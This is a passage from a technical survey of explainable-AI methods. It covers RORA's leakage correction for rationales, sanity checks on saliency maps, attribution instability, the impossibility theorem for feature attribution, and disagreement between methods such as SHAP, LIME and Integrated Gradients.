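*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) corrects for leakage in three steps. It first trains a very simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and uses Integrated Gradients to find the words this model relies on. A simple model can't follow reasoning, so these are likely to be the words that give the answer away. Next, another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer in turn, so that "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False" while the correct answer stays the same. Finally, RORA trains the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty unless it does equally well on each. Because the leaking words no longer indicate the correct answer, the evaluator learns to ignore them. The score then comes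 from the formula above.

They tested the method on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

| Rationale | Without correction | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| relevant facts and the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| the answer only | 0.673 | 0.038 |

With the correction, adding the answer to the facts makes almost no difference to the score, and the answer alone scores low. On the everyday questions, ECQA rationales scored 1.30 and CoS-E rationales 0.40, barely above the 0.33 for a plain restatement. For individual rationales written by four language models, the scores had a modest correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings, up from 0.05 for an earlier measure. Jiang and colleagues note that RORA doesn't check whether a rationale is factually correct. RORA measures support for the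 correct answer and doesn't use the model that wrote the rationale.

### High ratings and usefulness

People's ratings may not be a safer guide, because they reflect some qualities much more than others. In the GPT-3 experiments, raters' judgments of whether an explanation was acceptable had a correlation of 0.31 with its grammar and 0.05 with whether it contained new information.

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, 2022) tested whether explanations that people rate more highly are more useful to another model. They trained one version of the language model GPT-2 only to write explanations and a second version to predict labels as well. Three of the researchers rated 200 samples from each dataset, and a separate classifier used the explanations to answer the questions. On the ECQA dataset, the raters found valid reasoning in 28.5 per cent of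 the first version's explanations and 10.7 per cent of the second's. But the classifier answered 46.0 per cent of questions correctly with the first version's explanations and 46.8 per cent with the second's, compared with 33.8 per cent without any.

One question asks how an archaeologist felt when he saw artefacts he knew were fake. The option to explain, "painful memories", is wrong. The first version generated "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is sensible but mostly rearranges the input. The second generated "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person." This is nonsense, but Kunz and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that words like "embarrassed" may have given the classifier a hint about better options.

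The result is narrower than the title suggests. Usefulness here means help to a classifier, which may differ from help to a person making a decision. The mismatch between ratings and usefulness also appeared only between the two machine-written sets. Human-written explanations got the best validity rating, 49 per cent, and raised the classifier's accuracy to 94.5 per cent, although leakage may account for much of that increase. On e-SNLI, the two machine-written versions had similar ratings, and the classifier did slightly worse with either than with no explanation. The models were small even for 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but there is no obvious reason why larger models would make a rater's approval a better measure of usefulness.

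More recent work separates the qualities that a single rating mixes together. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) lists twelve, including plausibility, informativeness and faithfulness. But it defines faithfulness as support from either "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence", and the evidence can support a rationale that doesn't reflect the computation. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* replaces the raters with a large language model, which rates how misleading, informative and readable each rationale is. The more a rationale departs from the correct verdict, the more misleading it is rated. A rationale that accurately explained why a model wrongly judged a claim to be true would therefore be rated as misleading.

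## Does an attribution depend on the model?

Replacing a neural network's learned weights with random numbers erases everything it learned in training, so an attribution that describes what the network learned should change. A basic test compares attributions of the same input before and after the replacement, which doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. Some popular methods failed this test.

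### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on heatmaps for image classifiers. In the first version, called cascading randomization, they randomized the weights of the layer nearest the output, then those of the next layer as well, and so on down to the layer nearest the image, drawing a new map after each step. In the second, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depended on. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and several small networks for pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

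They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, all described above. They also tested Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the picture, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. They compared maps by the rank correlation of their scores, with and without signs, and by two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches, and the other measure compares the directions of edges. A gradient map and a map of random noise scored close to zero on all four measures.

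The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however many layers were random. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map with trained weights and with completely random ones. Gradients and Grad-CAM did change, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Measured by SSIM, though, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. Results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed: the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

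In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess about new ones. If doctors' diagnoses were shuffled among CT scans in this way and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have been about the connection between scans and diagnoses. Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into separate patches. Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained easy to see.

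### Why the maps look like outlines

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a picture. It uses no model and no training data, yet its output closely resembles some of these heatmaps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, but they would conclude the same from the edge detector's output.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a very small network, which slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights w over the picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

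∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ over k, l from −1 to 1 of a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l)

where a is 1 at places where the filter's response was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, a is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, some responses switch on or off and the gradient changes. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the weights are random. Real networks have many layers, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens there.

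Multiplying an attribution by the input picture adds another copy of the picture to the result. When a picture was multiplied by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the two products looked alike because both looked like the picture.

### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to an early version of the work, argue that the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients came from the way the researchers compared maps. The early version compared the sizes of the scores and ignored their signs. Suppose a picture has four pixels, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives these scores:

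| Pixel | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| black | 0 | 0 |
| black | 0 | 0 |
| grey | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| white | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The two columns rank the pixels in the same order when signs are ignored, giving a rank correlation of 1, but in exactly the reverse order when signs are kept, giving a correlation of −1. Black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical picture of a handwritten digit, also inflate the agreement because they score zero under any weights.

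On 50 such pictures, the correlation between maps, ignoring signs, stayed high as Sundararajan and Taly randomized the network. It fell to about 0.4 when the black pixels were left out, and to 0.0 when signs were included. A correlation of about 0.4 is expected from two maps that share only the picture they are multiplied by, because two products of the same digit and random numbers had an average correlation of 0.42.

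So Integrated Gradients scores do depend on the weights. Sundararajan and Taly add that this doesn't make the method trustworthy, and they accept that people look at pictures, not correlations. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score discards the sign, which is the part that changed. They propose showing positive and negative scores separately.

The problem is smaller for text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized BERT, an early language model that they had trained to classify film reviews. Integrated Gradients then gave very different word scores, with a median similarity to the originals near zero. This held with or without multiplication by the input. On photographs, leaving out the multiplication cut SSIM by almost half. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to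 how the method scores a word. Each number in the word's embedding gets its own score, and the word's score is their sum. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel, and an embedding has no outline that could remain visible in the result.

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) tests a less drastic change than randomizing a language model's weights, which leaves the model useless. It trains 200 copies of a language model on the same texts with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the training texts. It then takes the copies with equivalent accuracy and compares their word scores on texts that they all classify alike. Differences in the scores would not count against the attribution method, because two copies can reach the same label by relying on different words. They would matter to a company that retrains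 its model every month and expects last month's explanations to still apply.

### When the right map stays the same

Adebayo and colleagues assume that a good map must change when the model's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that this depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should respond to it and a random one can hardly respond to anything else. Even a perfect attribution method might therefore produce similar maps for both networks. Photographs with a single object in the middle may have the same problem.

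They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete pictures. Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and a random one. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Both networks were 99 per cent accurate, and each network's map highlighted the object its task required. They also joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one photograph determining the label. The trained network's map covered only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both. Plain gradients did as well as Guided Backpropagation on the tasks with added shapes and paired photographs.

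These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. But the method still isn't safe to use on ordinary photographs, where a user would see the same bird whether or not the network was trained. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that if both methods pass once the tasks are well chosen, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, do badly in tests that randomize the model's weights. Yet both beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in tests that blur the highest-scoring regions of a picture and measure how much the prediction falls.

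Part of the answer is that the similarity measures favor noisy maps. Binder and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a map of unrelated random numbers gets the lowest possible expected SSIM, and lower is better in this test. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, so they may do well for a reason that has little to do with the model's weights.

Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map must give the lake a low score both before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to outweigh weak ones even after randomization. If one signal entering a randomized layer is ten times as strong as another, and both get new weights from the same bell curve, the weaker one contributes more to the sum only about 6 per cent of the time. Some networks also have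 skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the old ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network had barely changed either.

The argument about the lower layers is convincing for the early steps of the cascade but much weaker at the end, when every layer is random. Guided Backpropagation's maps still looked the same at that point. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. They recommend using the check to test whether randomization changes a method's maps at all, but not to rank the methods whose maps do change.

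### The choice of measure

Researchers still run the check on new methods, and the result often depends on how they measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation. After full randomization, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, which suggests a clear failure, but the overlap between the top tenth of regions in each pair of maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth maps without negative scores. If two regions score 1.0 and 1.1 in one map and 1.1 and 1.0 in the other, the maps have a cosine similarity of 0.995 even though the ranking has reversed.

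SSIM can overstate or understate how much a map has changed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of a classifier and found that one version of its new method, SplitLRP, ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with a correlation of about 1.00. Yet SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56, which would indicate that the map had changed considerably. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, who found that strong signals survive randomization from the top, which can keep similarity deceptively high. In its own tests, LIME and Kernel SHAP had to give every part of the picture the same score once the network was fully random, because they learn about a model only from its outputs, and those no longer depended on which parts were visible.

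Randomizing from the bottom up doesn't leave the lower layers trained, and Binder and colleagues suggest it may be more informative. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains the similarity a network assigns to two inputs, tried both directions, and its maps lost their structure after one layer was randomized in either case.

### A method built to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, showed that gradient times input, which fails the checks when its maps are judged by eye, needs only a small change to pass. Their method computes a map for every label the network could have chosen. It keeps a positive score for the chosen label only if no other label scores higher at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other label scores lower. It sets all other scores to zero.

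In a network with 1,000 labels and random weights, any one label wins very few pixels, so the map is almost blank. Gupta and Arora found that randomizing any single layer was enough to cause this on photographs. With trained weights, the chosen label has a much higher output than the others and wins enough pixels to leave a recognisable picture, about as good as the original map.

The competition has some merit because it removes edges that score highly for every label, but it can also remove evidence. Suppose a network correctly labels a leopard, and the animal's spots count in favour of "leopard" but slightly more in favour of "cheetah". The spots get a score of zero, although painting them out might well change the answer. The check can't detect this because it only requires the map to change when the weights are random.

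An even simpler method, which uses the model's weights to seed a random-number generator and prints the resulting numbers as scores, would pass every time. The scores would change completely with any change to the model, but they would be worthless. Sarpong and Commey call the two checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Given the work of Yona and Greenfeld and of Binder and colleagues, "necessary" also has to be qualified. An attribution has to change only when the features the model relies on change, and randomizing the weights doesn't always change those features.

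### Adding a constant to every input

The opposite demand is that an attribution should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a network that read black as 0 and white as 1, and made a second one that read black as −1 and white as 0. If every input moves by m, changing the bias b of each unit in the first layer compensates exactly:

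b₂ = b₁ − w · m

The weights, gradients and predictions are the same in both networks, so Gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps, but gradient times input did not. If a white pixel has a gradient of 2, its score is 2 × 1 = 2 in the first network and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second. A black pixel with the same gradient goes from 0 to −2. The digit's white strokes therefore vanish from the second network's map, and only the background has nonzero scores.

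Integrated Gradients gave different scores for the two networks when the baseline was zero in both, and the same scores when it was black in both. As with Fahrenheit and Celsius, zero means different things in the two networks, black in one and white in the other. An analyst who shifts the baseline along with the pictures gets the same scores for any constant shift. Kindermans and colleagues are right that a user can easily overlook this, particularly with sound or text, where a bad baseline doesn't produce an obviously strange picture. But the result is stronger evidence against careless baselines than against the method. Gradient times input can't be corrected this way, because it always compares the input with zero.

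### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made every pixel of a photograph slightly brighter or darker at random. The network gave the same label with about the same confidence, but across 512 photographs, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. The overall shape of the maps was much more stable. Ghorbani and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately distort an explanation without changing the prediction.

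To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the nearby input x′ that changes the list of scores φ the most for its distance from x:

L(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

They searched for such inputs with seven methods on handwritten digits, and small changes affected all seven, LIME most. They also found a nearly identical copy of a dog photograph that received almost the same probability from the network (0.7307 instead of 0.7308) but had a very different gradient map. Some of LIME's instability comes from its random sampling, and an analyst can measure that part by running LIME twice on the same input.

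A gradient has no random component, so its instability must come from the network. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point against a hasty reading of their own results: each map correctly describes how the network responds to tiny changes at that particular input. A function with one feature shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The function's graph is a straight line with very small ripples. The gradient is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314, although the output has risen by only about 0.003. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by about 1. Both gradients are correct, but neither helps a person who wants to know about that overall change.

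*ExSum* (2022) gives an example that doesn't involve gradients. A decision tree first splits on whether a feature is above 3, then uses different features on each side, so a method that gave the same explanation for inputs with 2.99 and 3.01 would be wrong about at least one of them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves more generally that if tiny changes to the input can make a model's output jump, any explanation that follows the model's behaviour must be unstable too. The proof has to exclude explanations that never change, because these are perfectly stable. An edge detector would do well on stability for much the same reason, but it fails the test with random weights.

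Whether an unstable explanation is bad therefore depends on its use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer debugging a model should see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. They suggest that someone who wants to learn about the thing being modelled needs to see the features the model uses consistently for similar inputs, so the explanation should be even more stable than the model. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy has this second need, and a map that changes when the scan gets slightly noisier is a poor guide for her even if it accurately reflects the model.

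Two loan applicants on either side of a threshold like the one in the decision tree would get different explanations, and both would be correct. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that people may take such differences as proof that the model is unfair and reject the explanation or the whole system.

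## Does an attribution predict how the output would change?

A rejected loan applicant who receives a list of scores will probably want to use it to improve her next application. She may read a positive score as "raise this and the output rises" and a zero as "this does not matter". Researchers sometimes use similar wording. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which explains its risk predictions with marginal Shapley values, states that a positive score means "the feature generally increases the output of the model". If the feature is blood pressure, a doctor could easily take this to mean that lowering a patient's blood pressure would lower the predicted risk.

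Both readings fail even for a linear model. Suppose a lender computes

rating = 3 × income + 1 × savings

with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds. The applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 5, and the averages are 2 and 4. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so income gets 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 and savings get 1 × (5 − 4) = 1. Read literally, the −3 means that a higher income would lower her rating, when in fact it would raise it. Few people would make this mistake about income, because they know what lenders want, but they would have no such protection with an unfamiliar blood test. And an applicant with exactly the average income gets a score of zero for income, although it has the larger coefficient.

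A reader who knows the averages can recover the coefficient from this explanation by dividing the attribution, −3, by the distance from the average, −1, to get 3. This works only because the model is linear, so an extra pound of income has the same effect for everyone.

In other models a score can be zero because opposite effects cancel. The Shapley value of "bad" in "not bad" averages a fall of 0.4 and a rise of 0.3. If the model's probability for "bad" alone were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the fall would be 0.3 and the score would be zero. Masking "bad" in the full phrase would still cut the probability from 0.7 to 0.4. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs several models in which a feature gets a SHAP score of zero although changing it can change the prediction. Some of these models are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their output never changes faster than a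 fixed rate, so the problem also occurs in models without sudden jumps.

### The impossibility theorem

Knowing the baseline doesn't always help either. Take the model f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, where the output is 0, with a baseline that is +0.8 or −0.8 equally often. The outputs at the two baselines are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. With only one feature, every complete method must give it the whole difference:

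φ = 0 − 0.64 = −0.64

Yet the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, so raising x raises the output, to 0.11 at x = 1.1. Someone who trusted the negative score and lowered x to 0.9 to raise the output would get −0.09, and would have to lower x below zero before the output rose above its starting value. The repair for linear models gives the wrong answer here, because the input is higher than both baselines and a negative score would therefore seem to imply a negative slope.

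Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no cleverer way of reading the score can solve the problem in general. Bilodeau and colleagues published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. An analyst has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near one input, such as whether the output rises when a feature rises slightly. She sees the attribution and answers by some rule, which may involve chance. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when no is correct, each calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. For any attribution method that is complete and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the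 sums of their scores), and for any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An analyst could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and answering yes at random 70 per cent of the time, which gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes some that behave one way near the input and quite differently further away, as neural networks can. It also assumes that the baseline sometimes lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. Most baselines do, since an average applicant or a black picture is usually far from the input.

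The proof uses pairs of models that have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. In the example, f rises at x = 1. A second model, g, could equal 1 − x between 0.9 and 1.1, so that it falls at x = 1. As x decreases from 0.9 to 0.8, g could rise in a straight line to 0.64, then stay there for all lower values. Its output at x = 1 is 0 and its average over the two baselines is 0.64, so its score is also −0.64. Suppose the analyst's rule outputs "rising" with probability p when the score is −0.64. That probability is the same for both models, so the rule's sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. With more features, linearity lets such pairs be built one feature at a time.

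Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal value function are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them. It doesn't cover conditional SHAP. It also doesn't cover gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME or occlusion, because they aren't complete, but they may not predict output changes any better.

How often the sign is wrong depends on the model and the data. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a family of models like x² − x for which the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. For x² − x, if inputs and baselines are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sign is wrong for about 62 per cent of inputs.

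### Tests on trained networks

The networks people actually train may behave differently from the worst case over all possible networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including tables and images, and tested two uses of attributions. In the recourse task, the analyst wants to know which way to move a feature to get a better output, as the applicant does when planning her next application. In the spurious-feature task, the analyst wants to know whether the output depends on a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a tag in the corner of a photograph.

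Rules based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

Gradients can help on tabular data, plausibly because a gradient measures the response to a small change and involves no baseline. Their failure on images may come from the rapid fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues observed. If the gradient varies that much over tiny distances, it can't predict the effect of a change large enough to matter. The experiments suggest that the problem the theorem describes isn't limited to contrived functions, but eighty networks and two tasks can't establish that SHAP always predicts this poorly.

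Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and then querying the model. To find out whether raising a feature raises the output, an analyst can draw many inputs near the original, raise the feature in each one, and count how often the output goes up. The number of queries she needs depends on how rare she wants errors to be and how small an effect she needs to detect. A model for tabular data can process thousands of queries in moments, but the test would be expensive on a commercial language model that charges for each query. The analyst also has to decide what counts as near, as a user of LIME does, and each new question requires new queries. But testing a single proposed change, such as a different postcode on the same form, takes only one more query.

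### Contribution relative to a baseline

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values were never meant to predict changes. Kumar and colleagues describe the Shapley value as an attempt to answer the question "how much does player i contribute to the coalition?" In the example, −0.64 is the exact difference between the output at x = 1 and the average output at the baselines, so it is a correct answer for a person who asks why her result was lower than usual. Likewise, the −3 for income correctly describes how much the applicant lost by earning less than average.

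Sarpong and Commey distinguish a feature's causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature, from what most attribution methods compute, which is a quantity relative to a chosen reference distribution. They say that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. On this view, the theorem refutes only a way of using SHAP, not SHAP itself.

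The defence succeeds, but it gives up some of the uses that make attributions attractive, such as finding spurious features and advising rejected applicants, because these depend on how the model responds to changes. Even as a description of contribution, a single number can obscure large differences between baselines. The −0.64 is an average of +0.16, for the baseline of 0.8, and −1.44, for the baseline of −0.8.

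Attribution scores also don't specify which change to a feature would affect the output. *Signal or noise?*, a paper on networks that classify electrocardiograms, points out that a highlighted T-wave (one of the bumps in the trace of a heartbeat) could indicate its height, its shape or the length of the interval it belongs to. To learn what would alter the diagnosis, a cardiologist would have to try changing each one.

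The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence. It warns against "explainability nihilism", the belief that every method turns out to be arbitrary on close inspection. Its author found that several methods applied to the same model usually gave a coherent picture, but admits that this evidence is anecdotal. Two of the three methods in the example, permutation feature importance and partial dependence plots, also describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, where the peculiarities of single inputs average out.

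### What a reader must know about the model

The linear example suggested that an attribution can predict changes if the reader already knows that the model is simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they revised in November 2026, turn this into a theory for data in tables. They begin with everything a person knows about the model before seeing the explanation, expressed as a class of possible models F. For an input x₀, they compare two sets:

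F_predict = models in F that make the observed prediction at x₀

F_explain = models in F_predict that also have the observed explanation at x₀

The explanation is informative if learning it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. More precisely, for a large enough random sample of inputs, there must be a positive probability that some model in F_predict gives outputs on the sample that no model in F_explain can match. This is a weak requirement, because an explanation meets it even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀.

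Common methods don't meet this standard for rich classes of models. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have any slope at x₀ and still take any values a short distance away. This remains true even if the reader knows that the slope never exceeds some limit. Gradients become informative if she also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change, because the slope must then stay close to its value at x₀ for some distance. Gradients completely determine a linear function, but adding tiny ripples to the line, as in the previous section's example, is enough to make them uninformative.

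Marginal SHAP values depend on more of the model than gradients do, but Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for decision trees. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can divide the inputs into regions so small that it fits any finite sample of other people without affecting those outputs. A tree with at most K levels of questions has at most 2ᴷ regions, so fitting enough people limits the outputs it can give elsewhere, and the SHAP values then rule out some possibilities. The proof assumes continuous features, so two randomly chosen people almost never share an exact value for any feature. This is reasonable for blood pressure, but not for a feature with only a few categories.

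The most striking case concerns additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

Here the SHAP value of feature j is gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ, which is a fully satisfactory measure of contribution. But if each gⱼ can be a tree of unlimited depth, we can't use these values to predict the output for other inputs. For example, if an income of £30,000 added 0.2 to a rating, we can't infer what an income of £31,000 would add, because the function may jump anywhere between the two. The defence of SHAP as a measure of contribution and the objection that it can't predict changes are therefore both correct about this model.

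SHAP can fail even for simple models when features are correlated. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal in the data, and models whose output is constant on each cell of a grid and averages zero. Marginal SHAP also evaluates these models on inputs where the two features differ, which never occur. Changing the outputs on those inputs can produce any SHAP values possible for this class of models without changing any real person's prediction.

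Collecting more explanations doesn't help in the rich classes, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. A counterfactual explanation, which gives an input with a different decision, has a similar weakness. An applicant who learns that she would have been approved with an income of £35,000 can't conclude that £36,000 would also be enough. If the lender guarantees that this is the smallest change that would alter the decision, she also learns that no smaller change would work, but practical search procedures don't provide that guarantee.

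These theorems concern what a reader can rule out with certainty, and training rarely produces a model that fits any sample with microscopic regions. A person who considers smooth models more likely could reasonably learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave this probabilistic version to future work. They accept attribution methods for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend that whoever supplies the explanation also supply facts about the model's complexity or stability. Their positive results are limited, because an explanation can be informative in their sense without telling an applicant what to do.

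### Why methods disagree

The Shapley value of "bad" in "not bad" is −0.05, while occlusion gives it +0.3, because only the Shapley formula counts what "bad" does on its own. Masking "bad" in this review lowers the model's output by 0.3, as occlusion indicates, whereas the negative Shapley value would suggest that the output rises.

Methods can disagree even when the model is linear and every score is exact. For the applicant in the lending example, with zero as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, they give:

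| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 |
| gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | 3 | 5 |
| marginal Shapley values | −3 | 1 |

Income is the more important feature in the first and third rows, but with opposite signs. Savings are more important in the second. The gradient gives the effect of an extra £10,000, gradient times input gives what each amount adds to the rating, and the Shapley values give the difference from an average applicant.

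Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often such conflicts arise in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP report different quantities. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan's rejection in one explanation and against it in another.

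Krishna and colleagues derived six measures from the interviews. Four compare the k features with the largest absolute scores. The other two compare the order of any features the user selects. The last column gives each measure's value for the Shapley and occlusion scores for "not bad", with k = 2.

| Measure | What it records | "not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| feature agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain | 1 |
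| rank agreement | share that both lists have in the same position | 1 |
| sign agreement | share that both lists have with the same sign | 0.5 |
| signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0.5 |
| rank correlation | similarity of the two orders | 1 |
| pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 1 |

Four of the six measures show perfect agreement, because both methods rank "not" above "bad", and miss the conflict over the sign of "bad".

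They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets. The results varied too much between kinds of data to summarize with a single average. On COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, they explained a neural network that predicted whether a defendant would be rated high-risk. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but they compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. Sampling error can't explain the conflicts with Kernel SHAP, which used all 128 subsets of the features and so gave exact Shapley values. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.

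For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that on average about one word at most had the same position in both lists. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001. Some of the agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is to be expected, since both mask the same regions and fit a linear formula to the results.

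On tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The same pairs appear in the lending example, where the methods in each pair coincide exactly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, because a complex model is harder to approximate and different methods may get it wrong in different ways. That could explain why they found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks compared with logistic regression. But much of the disagreement on tabular data probably arises simply because the methods measure different things.

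If so, removing the disagreement isn't obviously desirable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. This could spare users confusion, but two methods can agree and both be poor at predicting how a change to the input would affect the output.

A single method can also give different scores for models that seem interchangeable. In *Signal or noise?*, networks trained on the same electrocardiograms with different random seeds all performed well, but the average correlation between their attributions was only 0.52. Implementation invariance, the axiom the paper appeals to, doesn't apply here. It requires equal scores only for networks that give the same output for every input, and networks with similar accuracy can give different outputs.

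### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, to compare pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. In 68 per cent of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. If they saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on, or that it depended. They picked Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7 per cent.

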